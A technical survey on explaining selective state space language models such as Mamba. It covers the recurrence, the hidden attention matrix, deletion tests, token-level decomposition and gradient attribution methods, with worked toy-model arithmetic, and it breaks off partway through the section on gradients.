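# Explaining state space sequence models: attention maps, gradients and dynamical-systems analysis

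## How selective state space models work and what an explanation should show

A state space model, or SSM, is a neural network layer that processes a sequence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It carries information from earlier tokens forward in a hidden state, a list of numbers whose length is fixed regardless of the length of the text. The equations come from control theory and date back to Rudolf Kalman's work in 1960. Since 2023, language models built from these layers, especially the Mamba family, have competed with transformers, the architecture of most large language models. A transformer computes a weight for every pair of tokens as part of its normal operation, and people who want to know which earlier words it used often start with those weights. Mamba doesn't compute these weights, so an explanation needs another way to show which parts of a text the model relied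 on, what its state holds, and how it got from the text to its answer.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025) wrote in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* that attention analysis is "fundamentally inapplicable" to SSMs, which have no attention to inspect. They argued that gradient methods and probes do run on these models but make no use of their mathematical structure. A gradient measures after the fact how sensitive the output is to each input, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on internal activations) can show that the state encodes some property but not how it came to do so. In their view, concepts from dynamical systems and control, which researchers had already applied to simple recurrent networks, should fill the gap, and they proposed an influence score adapted from control theory. They had practical uses in mind, such as a clinician who needs to know which sentences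 in a patient's history drove a diagnosis drafted by an SSM.

The word "inapplicable" is disputable, because unrolling an SSM's recurrence produces a table of weights between tokens, called the hidden attention matrix. Judging that dispute, or the ones about gradients and dynamics, requires some familiarity with the equations.

SSMs lack the attention maps that attention layers produce. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) describes attention as a computation that assigns a score to every pair of positions in a sequence. Usually, the layer turns each token into a query, a key and a value vector. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. An attention map is the table of these weights, with a row for each token that reads and a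 column for each token that it reads from. A weight of 0.8 in the column for "Paris" means that the value vector at "Paris" has an 80 percent share in the average. Mabrok and Zafari acknowledge that how much such a table explains is a matter of debate.

Attention also takes a lot of computation and memory. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the full table has a million entries, and each attention layer has several such tables. While generating text, the model must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes the trade-off in terms of compression, with attention not compressing the context at all and a recurrent model having to compress it into a state of limited size. This compression saves memory but makes the model harder to explain, because no separate record of a token remains once the layer has merged it into the state.

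### The recurrence

At each token t, an SSM layer updates its state and then reads an output from it:

h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

with Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A) and B̄_t = Δ_t B_t.

Here x_t is the input, y_t the output and h_t the state, which starts at zero. The transition Ā_t sets how much of the old state is kept. B̄_t sets how strongly the layer writes the new input into each coordinate of the state, and C_t sets how much each coordinate contributes to the output. The layer computes Ā_t and B̄_t using A, a set of negative numbers fixed after training, and the step size Δ_t, a positive number that it recomputes at each token.

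Mamba-1 runs a separate copy of this recurrence on every channel, meaning every entry of the vector that represents a token inside the layer. In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, each layer has 5,120 channels with 16 state coordinates each, according to Danielle and Paulo's code walkthrough on LessWrong. The state of one layer is therefore 81,920 numbers, regardless of how many tokens the model has read.

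Δ_t provides most of the control over memory. The layer computes it by applying softplus, log(1 + e^z), to a linear function of the token's vector, so it is always positive. Since A is negative, exp(Δ_t A) falls between 0 and 1. As Danielle and Paulo note, this keeps the state from growing exponentially as the text gets longer. It also means that gradients along the recurrence itself, with the step sizes held constant, can only fade over long sequences, although Mabrok and Zafari warn that gradients in these models may either fade or blow up.

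When Δ_t is large, the model erases most of the old state and writes the new input strongly; when Δ_t is small, it keeps the old state nearly intact and writes little. Δ_t thus controls both erasing and writing, which complicates the explanations discussed later. Gu and Dao call the model selective because Δ_t, B_t and C_t all depend on the current token. Mabrok and Zafari also list A as input-dependent, but in Gu and Dao's design A is constant and only Ā_t varies, through Δ_t.

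SSMs start out as differential equations in continuous time, h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), and the step size Δ_t converts them into discrete steps. Gu and Dao's paper does this with the zero-order hold, which gives B̄_t = (Δ_t A)⁻¹(exp(Δ_t A) − I) Δ_t B_t, but the released code uses the simpler B̄_t = Δ_t B_t. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out this mismatch in *Mamba-3* and derive a justification for the simpler rule, which Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 both use. The two rules nearly agree when Δ_t A is close to zero and differ more as it moves away from zero.

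A toy model with a single state coordinate makes the arithmetic concrete. Let A = −1 and B = C = 1, so that the output equals the state. Three tokens bring inputs x = (2, 1, 3) with step sizes Δ = (0.693, 0.693, 0.105). The transition is then 0.5 at each of the first two tokens and 0.9 at the third, and the state runs as follows:

h_1 = 0.5 × 0 + 0.693 × 2 = 1.386

h_2 = 0.5 × 1.386 + 0.693 × 1 = 1.386

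h_3 = 0.9 × 1.386 + 0.105 × 3 ≈ 1.563

Token 3 has the largest input but barely changes the state, because its step size is small. Token 2 halves the state and then restores it to exactly its previous level. Under the zero-order hold, the same inputs would give states of about 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. An analysis that takes its weights from the printed formula therefore describes a somewhat different model from the one people run.

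### From S4 to Mamba-3

The general form of the recurrence has stayed the same since 2021, but each generation of models has changed the state transition, so an explanation method that works for one version can fail on the next.

| Model | What multiplies the old state | What depends on the current token |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | A constant matrix | Nothing except the input itself |
| Mamba-1 | A separate decay for each coordinate | Δ, B, C |
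| Mamba-2 | One decay for all coordinates in a head | Δ, B, C |
| Mamba-3 | One decay per head, plus a rotation of pairs of coordinates | Δ, A, B, C and the rotation angle |

S4, introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021), uses the same terms at every token. (Its conversion rule is the bilinear method, so the exponential formula for Ā does not hold.) Because the terms are constant, an input from k steps back always reaches the output with the weight C Ā^k B̄, regardless of the words in between. The layer is therefore a convolution, and one list of weights, computed once, covers every text, which is close to ideal for explaining the layer.

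S4 handles language poorly because its decay and writing don't depend on the tokens it reads. Gu and Dao tested layers on selective copying, a task in which the model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at irregular distances among filler. A network with S4 layers reached 18.3 percent accuracy, and the same network with selective layers reached 97.0 percent. Placing S4 inside the full Mamba block, which adds a multiplicative gate, raised its accuracy only to 56.4 percent, while the same block with selective layers reached 99.8 percent. The difference therefore comes from letting the tokens control the decay and the writing. As a result, the weight connecting two tokens depends on everything between them and can't be computed before the text is seen.

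In Mamba-1 the matrix A is diagonal, so each state coordinate, or state mode, evolves separately and decays at its own rate. By default, Gu and Dao start the diagonal values of A at −1, −2, −3 and so on, down to −16 when there are 16 coordinates, and initialise the constant part of the step size to give values between 0.001 and 0.1. With these settings, the slowest coordinate of a channel loses half its content in between 7 and 700 tokens at the start of training, depending on the channel, and the fastest of 16 coordinates does so sixteen times sooner. Training then changes the decay rates, and each token's own step size, Δ_t, lengthens or shortens the half-lives.

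Mamba-2 gives up this variety. Dao and Gu divide the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and make every coordinate in a head decay by the same factor. This lets the layer use the matrix-multiplication units of modern chips, so it runs two to eight times faster than Mamba-1's implementation and can have a much larger state. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) describes how a head's state shrinks between writes but keeps its direction. A Mamba-2 model can still hold some things longer than others, but only if they are stored in different heads.

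Decay of this kind cannot by itself track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, because the state must flip with every 1, and multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 never flips it. A rotation can flip the state. In an example from Lahoti and colleagues, a two-dimensional state turns by 180 degrees at each 1 and stays put at each 0. Their model, Mamba-3, combines the decay with such rotations, using angles that depend on the token. It almost perfectly solves arithmetic tasks on which Mamba-2, and Mamba-3 without the rotations, do no better than guessing. Liang and Song interpret the rotations as damped oscillations. Mamba-3 also writes a share of the previous token's input into the state along with the current one, so its update has three terms where the earlier models have two.

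Mamba-3's rotation matters more for explanation than its extra term. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, a token's contribution to the state can only shrink over time, so its size is easy to interpret. In Mamba-3, the contribution can also rotate as it shrinks, so a token that at first supports an output can later count against it.

### The rest of the block

The recurrence is one step in a Mamba block, and a model stacks many of these blocks. The smallest released Mamba, with 130 million parameters, has 24, and the largest has 64. The blocks pass information to each other through the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every block adds its output. Danielle and Paulo trace one block in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-1, where the residual stream has 1,024 entries per token.

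The block first normalises the token's vector, rescaling it to a standard size. Two linear projections then each expand the vector to 2,048 channels. The first output feeds the recurrence, and the second is used as a gate. A short convolution mixes each channel of the first output with that channel's values at the three preceding tokens. An activation function called SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, then adds a nonlinearity. The block computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from the result and runs the recurrence on that same result. A direct path adds a multiple of the recurrence's input to its output. The block then passes the second projection's output through SiLU and multiplies the recurrence's output by it, channel by channel. A last projection reduces the 2,048 channels to 1,024, and the block adds them to the residual stream.

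Later versions change the block's design. Mamba-2 computes Δ, B and C directly from the block's input, in parallel with the other projections, and adds a second normalisation after the gate. Mamba-3 removes the short convolution, which its three-term update can replace, and normalises B and C. Models made only of Mamba-3 layers also omit the normalisation after the gate.

The recurrence alone can explain only part of a model's behavior. In a Mamba-1 layer, the convolution mixes each input with the previous three before it reaches the state. The recurrence is linear in its inputs only when Δ, B and C are held fixed, but they are functions of those inputs. The gate can cancel a channel at the current token even when the state's contribution to it is large. Above the first block, the vector at the position of "Paris" also contains whatever information the lower blocks brought in from elsewhere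 in the text, so a weight on that position is not exactly a weight on the word. An explanation of a whole model needs to account for each of these steps or state which ones it omits.

Large models often combine SSM layers with attention layers, which makes them harder to explain. Lahoti and colleagues report that recent large hybrid models using Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, a related recurrent layer, match pure transformers and are much more efficient. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, surveyed 59 model releases up to September 2026 and found growing use of designs that alternate mechanisms from layer to layer. The proportions vary widely. Jamba has about one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, while Zamba2 alternates between two attention blocks that it reuses throughout a Mamba network. Falcon-H1 combines both mechanisms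 within each layer, with about two SSM heads per attention head in its 7-billion-parameter version. Ordinary attention maps are available for such models, but in Jamba they cover only about one layer in eight, and information can also travel across the text through the other seven. Mabrok and Zafari tested only pure Mamba models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters.

### What an explanation may offer, and how to test it

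People who want a model's output explained may be asking different questions, and each question has a different answer for the toy model.

The clinician in Mabrok and Zafari's example wants to know which inputs mattered. An attribution shows this by giving every input token a score for its contribution to the output. In the toy model, it would score how much each of the inputs 2, 1 and 3 contributed to the final 1.563.

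Someone else may want to know what the state contains, for instance whether it still holds a patient's name mentioned two pages earlier. In the toy model, the state is 1.386 after both the first and second tokens, so no probe could tell from that number whether the second token had arrived. Such collisions are much rarer with sixteen coordinates that decay at different rates, but two different histories can still produce the same state because the state keeps only a compressed record of the input.

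A third interest is how the computation runs. For the toy model, a fair answer is that the update at token 2 erased half of the state and wrote back the same amount. This describes a process rather than giving a score or a list of contents, and it is useful because it lets someone predict what would happen if the step size at token 2 were smaller.

Some of the disagreement over SSMs comes from judging a method by a question it wasn't designed to answer. Mabrok and Zafari criticize probes for not showing how inputs control the state, but probes are meant to find out what the state contains. They also criticize gradients as after-the-fact sensitivity measures, an objection that is stronger when the goal is to explain how the computation runs than when it is to rank input tokens. Experiments can determine whether gradients also rank the tokens wrongly, which would be a real defect.

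The standard for judging an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model actually used, as opposed to what a reader finds convincing. A method that highlights the symptom a doctor would have picked can look convincing even if the model based its diagnosis on the name of the hospital. Mabrok and Zafari make a related point, citing Jain and Wallace's finding on transformers that a high attention weight does not guarantee a high influence, since later layers may transform or cancel what an earlier one passed on.

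The usual check for attributions is a deletion test. The experimenter removes the input's tokens one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the output after each removal, for example the probability of the model's original answer. If the ranking is faithful, the probability drops early and steeply, well before it does when tokens are removed in random order. When tokens are removed from the lowest score to the highest, the probability should hold steady until late in the test.

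The test has known weaknesses. A text with many tokens removed is unlike the training data, so the output may fall because the input is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. If two tokens carry the same information, removing either one alone may not change the output, which makes both look unimportant.

Selective SSMs add a difficulty because Δ_t controls both how much of the old state is kept and how strongly the new input is added, so a token's measured importance can depend on how it is removed. If token 2 is deleted from the toy sequence, the model reads the inputs 2 and 3 with step sizes 0.693 and 0.105. Its final state is 0.9 × 1.386 + 0.105 × 3 = 1.563, the same as before, so by this measure token 2 has no effect. If token 2 instead keeps its step size and only its input is set to zero, it still halves the state but adds nothing back, and the final state drops to 0.939.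 Token 1 causes the same drop under either procedure, and token 3 causes a smaller change under both.

So token 2 ranks last under one deletion method and joint first under the other. In a real Mamba, the second method requires intervening inside the layer. The layer computes Δ_t from the same vector that supplies the input, so blanking the word in the text would change both. A deletion score for a selective model is hard to interpret unless the experimenter states which method they used.

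## Whether a state space model has attention maps

Mabrok and Zafari are right that an SSM such as Mamba never compares the current token with an earlier one while it runs. When the toy model from the previous section reaches token 3, it has only a state of 1.386, a new input and a step size, so there is no earlier token to attach a weight to. Mabrok and Zafari (2025) made the same argument in *X-VMamba* about vision models, which read an image as a sequence of patches. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, lists the lack of attention weights among the main limitations of SSM-based language models, since developers have trouble tracing a decision or debugging a failure without them.

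The compressed state is also hard to interpret directly. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines models trained on associative recall, a task in which the text lists pairs of keys and values and the model must later supply the value for a given key. The raw state of these models showed no clear pattern, and the pairs became visible only after projection onto the vocabulary.

An SSM also has no counterpart to the softmax, the step in a transformer that makes attention weights sum to 1, so that more weight on one token leaves less for the others. An SSM layer writes token 2 into its state without comparing the importance of tokens 1 and 2.

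### The older dispute over attention as explanation

How much a model loses by lacking attention maps depends on how much the maps explain, which researchers were debating well before Mamba. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that attention weights often fail to show why a model made its prediction. Its main experiments used bidirectional LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, with one attention layer on top that takes a weighted average of the hidden states. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge notes and answering questions about news articles. Mabrok and Zafari nevertheless cite the result as a finding about transformers.

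Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures of importance: gradients, and the change in output when one word is left out. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on a newsgroup task. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. When they replaced the model's LSTM encoder with one that processes each word separately, tau between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the LSTM lowered the agreement, because it mixes information from all the words into each hidden state before the attention layer assigns weights.

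They then shuffled the attention weights at random, which often barely changed the prediction, even where the model had put most of its attention on one word. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found very different ones. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", with the same prediction. Positive diabetes cases were an exception, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

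Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and fitted new ones for each text separately, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own on the classification tasks:

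- They forced the attention layer to weight all words equally. On two news datasets this cost less than 0.01 in F1, a standard accuracy measure, so attention did little there and its weights could hardly explain anything. On diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight models from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. For negative diabetes cases it already varied a lot, which makes the substitute weights less surprising.
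- They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes notes this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's substitutes did. As guides for the simpler network the new weights were mostly poor, scoring 0.700 on film reviews against 0.905 for the originals.

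The third test gives good evidence that trained attention weights carry information about which words matter. The fourth shows that other weights can also fit a model's predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this is a problem for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing matters most for SSMs, because their upper layers also read vectors that already combine several words. These doubts will also apply to any attention maps recovered from Mamba.

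### Unrolling the recurrence

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that anyone can compute pairwise weights for a Mamba layer, even though the layer itself never does. The method is to write out the recurrence step by step, starting from an empty state:

h_1 = B̄_1 x_1

h_2 = Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + B̄_2 x_2

h_3 = Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + Ā_3 B̄_2 x_2 + B̄_3 x_3

Each input appears in its own term, multiplied by the transitions of all the tokens that came after it. Since y_i = C_i h_i, the output at token i is a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point:

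y_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j, with α_ij = C_i (Ā_{j+1} ⋯ Ā_i) B̄_j

The numbers α_ij form the hidden attention matrix. Substituting Ā_k = exp(Δ_k A) and B̄_j = Δ_j B_j turns the product of exponentials into an exponential of a sum:

α_ij = C_i exp(A Σ_k Δ_k) Δ_j B_j, with k running from j+1 to i

The weight depends on how strongly token j was written to the state (Δ_j B_j), how much of it remains, and how strongly token i reads that part of the state (C_i). How much remains depends on the sum of the step sizes between the two tokens, which works like elapsed time. Two tokens fifty positions apart can be close in elapsed time if the tokens between them have small step sizes.

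The 2024 preprint has A outside the exponential in this formula. In the toy model, that would give a weight of about −1.54 from token 1 to token 3 instead of the correct 0.312. Ali and colleagues (2025) corrected the formula in the conference version. They also changed their description of the layer from a variant of causal self-attention to a variant of causal linear attention, which is more accurate because linear attention omits the softmax.

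The full matrix for the toy model, with A = −1 and B = C = 1, is:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.347 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.105 |

Multiplying the last row by the inputs 2, 1 and 3 gives contributions of 0.624, 0.624 and 0.315, which add up to the output of 1.563. Token 2 has twice the weight of token 1, but they contribute equally because token 1's input is twice as large. A heatmap of the weights alone would rank token 2 first. Similarly, a token with a high attention weight in a transformer contributes little if its value vector is small.

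This derivation shows that the weights exist. For a given text, they are exact and come entirely from quantities that the layer computes. Compression doesn't prevent the derivation, because the matrix describes how inputs contribute to outputs and can be calculated without decoding the state. In the associative-recall models, *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* found that the hidden attention maps were close to the ideal map of a model that compresses nothing, even though the raw state was unreadable.

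But compression limits which maps are possible. In the table, the first two entries of the last row are 0.9 times those of the row above. With one state coordinate, tokens 1 and 2 have merged into a single number, so every later output must weight them in the same ratio, 1 to 2. In a transformer, the ratio can change at every token. A Mamba channel with 16 coordinates allows more maps, but any block of the matrix that links earlier inputs to later outputs has a rank of at most 16.

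### Why the matrix depends on the text

One could unroll S4 in the same way, but its weights depend only on the distance between tokens. With a transition of 0.5 and a write strength of 0.693 at every token, its last row would be 0.173, 0.347 and 0.693 for every text. Ali and colleagues prove that S4 and several related models mix tokens with fixed weights, while a selective SSM mixes them according to their content. Two other designs, GSS and Hyena, mix tokens with fixed weights and use the content only to scale the result at each position.

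Mamba's matrix varies with the input because Δ, B and C are computed from the tokens. Before the softmax, a transformer's attention score depends only on the two tokens it connects, whereas in Mamba every token between those two can also weaken the connection. Ali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of reporting, at each position in a string of zeros and ones, how many ones have occurred in a row. A single SSM channel can do this by letting each zero erase the state, but a single attention head of width one can't do it even for three tokens.

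That example uses an idealised SSM whose transition can be exactly zero, whereas Mamba's can only approach it. Ali and colleagues also claim that one SSM channel can express every function that a transformer head can, but their proof covers only a transformer head with the softmax removed.

### From thousands of matrices to one map

A transformer layer has one attention matrix per head. A Mamba-1 layer has one hidden attention matrix per channel, and each of these is the sum of N simpler matrices, one for each state coordinate. Ali and colleagues compare two small vision models, one with 384 Mamba channels per layer and one with 3 attention heads. The Mamba layer has 128 times as many matrices, or about 2,000 times as many if N is 16 and the simpler matrices are counted separately. The Mamba language model with 2.8 billion parameters has 64 layers, and its channels produce 327,680 matrices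 in total for one text. Computing these matrices also brings back the quadratic scaling with sequence length that the recurrence avoids.

The matrices are related because all channels in a layer share B and C and differ only in A and Δ. The channels therefore read and write in a common pattern but retain information for different lengths of time. It still isn't feasible to inspect the matrices one by one, so any practical method has to combine them.

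Ali and colleagues adapt attention rollout, a technique for tracing influence through a stack of transformer layers. At each layer, they average the hidden attention matrices over all channels and add the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, which carries each token's vector past the block unchanged. They then multiply the matrices of all layers together. In an image classifier, the row for the classification token (an extra token from which the model reads its answer) gives one score for each patch. The resulting map is the same for every class. For a class-specific version, which they call Mamba-Attribution, they multiply each layer's averaged matrix by the averaged gradient of the class score and set negative results to zero, then add the identity matrix and combine the layers as before.

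They also compared maps from a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model with maps from Pythia, a transformer of similar size. The maps look alike, and in both models links between distant tokens appear mainly in deeper layers. This is weak evidence of similarity because the Mamba maps show absolute values rescaled to a common range, which hides the signs and makes columns with little activity look more active than they are. The vision maps, averaged over the test set, showed a pattern more specific to the architecture, in which patches close to the classification token in the reading order influenced it more than distant ones. The placement of that token therefore affects which parts of the image have the most influence.

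Other researchers have since used the hidden matrix. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) applies it to a model that scores how proteins fit together, and *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) blocks individual entries of the matrix to trace how factual information moves through the model.

### Adding the convolution and the gate

The matrix α covers the recurrence but not the block's short convolution, SiLU activation or gate. A second paper by the same three researchers, *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024), represents each of these steps as a matrix too.

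The convolution is already linear, so it becomes a matrix M whose rows contain shifted copies of the filter. SiLU, being a multiplication by a sigmoid, becomes a diagonal matrix Z that holds the sigmoid values for the given text. The gate becomes a second diagonal matrix, W′, with the gate's value at each token. For one channel, the block then computes:

y = H x, with H = W′ α Z M

From right to left in the formula, M blends each token with the three before it, Z rescales the result, α carries it forward in time, and W′ controls how much of it gets through at the receiving token. For Mamba-2, another diagonal matrix on the left accounts for the extra normalisation. The formula omits bias terms and the linear layers that mix channels because these don't move information between tokens.

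The convolution can change which of two tokens has more weight, even when α stays the same. Suppose that the step sizes in the toy model are unchanged, Z and W′ have no effect, and a filter mixes half of each token with half of the one before it. Token 1 now reaches the state both at its own position and at position 2, so its weight in the last row is 0.5 × 0.312 + 0.5 × 0.624 = 0.468. Token 2 gets 0.364 and token 3 gets 0.053, so token 1 now has more weight than token 2.

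Trained associative-recall models use the convolution to shift each key one position forward, so that it lands at the same position as its value. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* describes the resulting operation as comparing the query with the key at one position and returning the value at the next. A map of α alone would show a strong weight at the value's position but would not show that the preceding word produced the match.

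The fuller matrix also did better in deletion tests on ImageNet photographs. The researchers blacked out between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve, which is smaller for a better method.

| How the scores were built | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, full matrix | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
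| Averaged matrices | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Matrices combined with gradients | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |

The two Mamba columns can be compared fairly because both methods explain the same model. The full matrix also scored higher when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, a test in which higher scores are better. It raised the gradient-based score from 39.6 to 51.3, compared with 48.1 for the transformer.

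Comparing Mamba with the transformer is more doubtful. In the first paper, Ali and colleagues warned that these tests can rank methods on one model but can't show that one model is easier to explain than another. With the first version of the matrix, Mamba's accuracy fell faster than the transformer's when low-ranked pixels were blacked out first, and usually also when high-ranked pixels were. Ali and colleagues suggested that Mamba might simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

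To find out which component mattered most, Wolf and colleagues left out parts of H and compared the resulting maps with hand-drawn outlines of the main object. They scored the match by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between two regions as a percentage of their combined area.

| Components in the matrix | mIoU |
|---|---|
| All | 62.5 |
| Without SiLU | 62.4 |
| Without the gate | 55.8 |
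| Recurrence only | 53.2 |
| Without the convolution | 50.6 |

The convolution and the gate clearly matter, while SiLU makes almost no difference. Leaving out only the convolution gave a worse map than leaving out everything except the recurrence. The components evidently interact, so adding another doesn't guarantee a better map.

This second test is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than the deletion test. A map scores well if it covers the object, but a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them should produce a map of the water. The ablation therefore shows which components make the maps look right to people. The components might rank differently by how well they capture what the model uses, and the deletion results can't show this because they compare only the complete versions. There is also little independent work. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (October 2026),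 which compares explanations for three types of vision model, still found only a limited number of thorough studies of explanation methods for Mamba.

### Splitting the output by token

H describes one channel at a time and leaves out the linear layers at either end of the block, but a user wants to know how much one token contributed to the whole vector that the block produces. In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) set out to compute this contribution for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. They followed earlier work on transformers, which splits a layer's output at token i into a sum of vectors, T_i(x_1) + T_i(x_2) + …, one for each input token.

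For Mamba-1, the derivation follows token j through the block:

1. The input projection and the convolution send token j to up to four positions, from j to j+3. Call the piece that arrives at position p u_{j→p}. Up to four tokens contribute pieces to each position, and the convolution adds them up.
2. SiLU acts on that sum.
3. The recurrence carries the result from position p to token i with the weight α_ip, separately for each channel. When p equals i, the direct path D adds its own multiple.
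4. The gate g_i multiplies each channel, and the output projection W_o combines the channels into the final vector.

All of these steps except the second, SiLU, are linear once the step sizes, the other input-dependent terms and the gate are fixed at their values for the given text. A linear step can process each token's piece separately and add up the results. SiLU can't, because SiLU(a + b) generally differs from SiLU(a) + SiLU(b). If two tokens each send a piece of size 1, SiLU of their sum is 1.762, but SiLU applied to each piece gives 0.731, or 1.462 in total. The remaining 0.30 arises only when both tokens are present, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

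Pitorro and Treviso get around this with an approximation. They tried replacing SiLU with simple polynomials, but the smallest error came from applying SiLU to each piece separately and accepting the mismatch. Token j's contribution is then:

T_i(x_j) = W_o [ g_i ⊙ Σ_p (α_ip + D if p = i) SiLU(u_{j→p}) ]

where ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel and p runs from j to j+3, but not past i. For Mamba-2, they also fix the scale of the extra normalisation at the value it had for the given text, and drop its constant offset.

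This vector has to be reduced to a single number, and the simplest way is to take its length. Another method, called ALTI, measures how much smaller the block's output gets when the contribution is removed, sets negative values to zero, and rescales the results so that each row sums to 1. A third measures how far the contribution pushes the model towards a particular next word. On copying and translation tasks, the per-layer maps matched the known word alignments better than hidden attention did.

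The approximation gets worse with depth. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 with 370 million parameters, Pitorro and Treviso measured an error of 0.21 over the first 16 layers, 0.45 over the next 16 and 0.57 over the last 16. They then removed the SiLU activation between the convolution and the recurrence and trained the model further. This made the split exact, with zero error in every layer. The modified model scored 83.3 on COMET for translation quality, close to the 83.4 of the original and the 83.6 of a model that kept SiLU and received the same extra training. The result is encouraging for building more transparent models, but it comes from one model size and one German-to-English dataset. It also doesn't help explain a model that is already deployed, because the split is exact only for the retrained model.

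Holding each sigmoid at its value for the full sum, as the matrix Z in Wolf and colleagues' formula does, also makes the pieces add up, and it needs no retraining. In the example, the sigmoid of 2 is 0.881, so each token gets 0.881 and the total is exactly 1.762. But the 0.881 itself depends on both tokens. LATIM already involves the same compromise, because it holds the step sizes and the gate fixed. An exact total doesn't make a split correct, since several splits can add up to the same output but differ in how they divide what the tokens produced together.

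### How the maps still differ from attention

Hidden attention weights can be negative, because B and C can have either sign. Tokens can also cancel each other in a transformer, where the weights are positive but the entries of the value vectors can have either sign. Negative weights cause problems when a method averages over channels, as rollout does. If token 1 has a weight of 0.6 in one channel and −0.6 in another, the average is zero and the map shows no connection. But if the output projection adds the first channel and subtracts the second, and the inputs are both 1, the token contributes 1.2. LATIM avoids this problem by applying the model's output projection before reducing anything to a single number, which is a strong reason to prefer it over plain averages.

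The rows don't add up to 1 either. In the toy model they add up to 0.693, 1.040 and 1.041, and in a real layer the totals also depend on B and C. Rescaling each row would fix this, but it would make a token that uses almost nothing from the past look the same as one that uses a great deal.

The problem is more serious for rollout. In a transformer, each attention row adds up to 1, so after suitable rescaling every entry in the final product is still a share. In Mamba, the identity matrix that represents the residual stream is added to a matrix whose entries can have any magnitude. How rollout divides credit between the layer and the residual stream therefore depends partly on the scale of α, which is a poor guide to how much the block changes the token's vector. The good deletion scores suggest that the rankings are still useful, but the individual numbers can't be read as shares, as they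 can in a transformer.

The coefficients α in the linear equation y = αx hold only for the text that produced them, and a transformer's attention weights also change with the input. The most consequential difference between the two architectures is how the weights change. Deleting a token from a single attention layer, with the other queries and keys left alone, makes the softmax scale up all the remaining weights by the same factor. Deleting a token from an SSM layer increases the weights on earlier tokens, because it removes one source of decay, and leaves the weights on later tokens unchanged.

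This explains why deleting token 2 from the toy model leaves the output at 1.563. Token 2's contribution of 0.624 disappears, but token 1's weight doubles from 0.312 to 0.624, which raises token 1's contribution by 0.624. The hidden attention matrix correctly predicts the effect of setting token 2's input to zero while keeping its step size. It doesn't show that token 2 was also reducing token 1's weight, because that effect comes from how the matrix changes when token 2 is deleted.

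## Gradient methods and the changes they need

A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in one input through every path in the model, including the one through the step size. It therefore includes a token's effect on the weights of other tokens, which the hidden attention matrix omits. Gradient methods apply to any model whose output is a differentiable function of its inputs, including Mamba. Their scores can still be unfaithful, and the simplest methods give badly wrong scores on selective models without changes to how the gradient passes through certain layers.

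### From gradients to scores

Let f be the output to explain, usually a logit (the score for a class or a next word before conversion to a probability), and let x_i be the input at token i. In a language model x_i is a vector, so the methods below score each entry and add up the scores.

Gradient × input multiplies each input by its derivative:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

For a linear function with no constant term, this is exactly what each input contributed. For any other function it extrapolates from the slope at a single point, which may be unrepresentative. SmoothGrad averages the slope over m copies of the input, each with random noise ε_k added:

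R_i = (1/m) Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i (x + ε_k)

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input x⁰, such as all zeros, and averages the slope along the straight line from there to the real input:

R_i = (x_i − x_i⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x⁰ + s(x − x⁰)) ds

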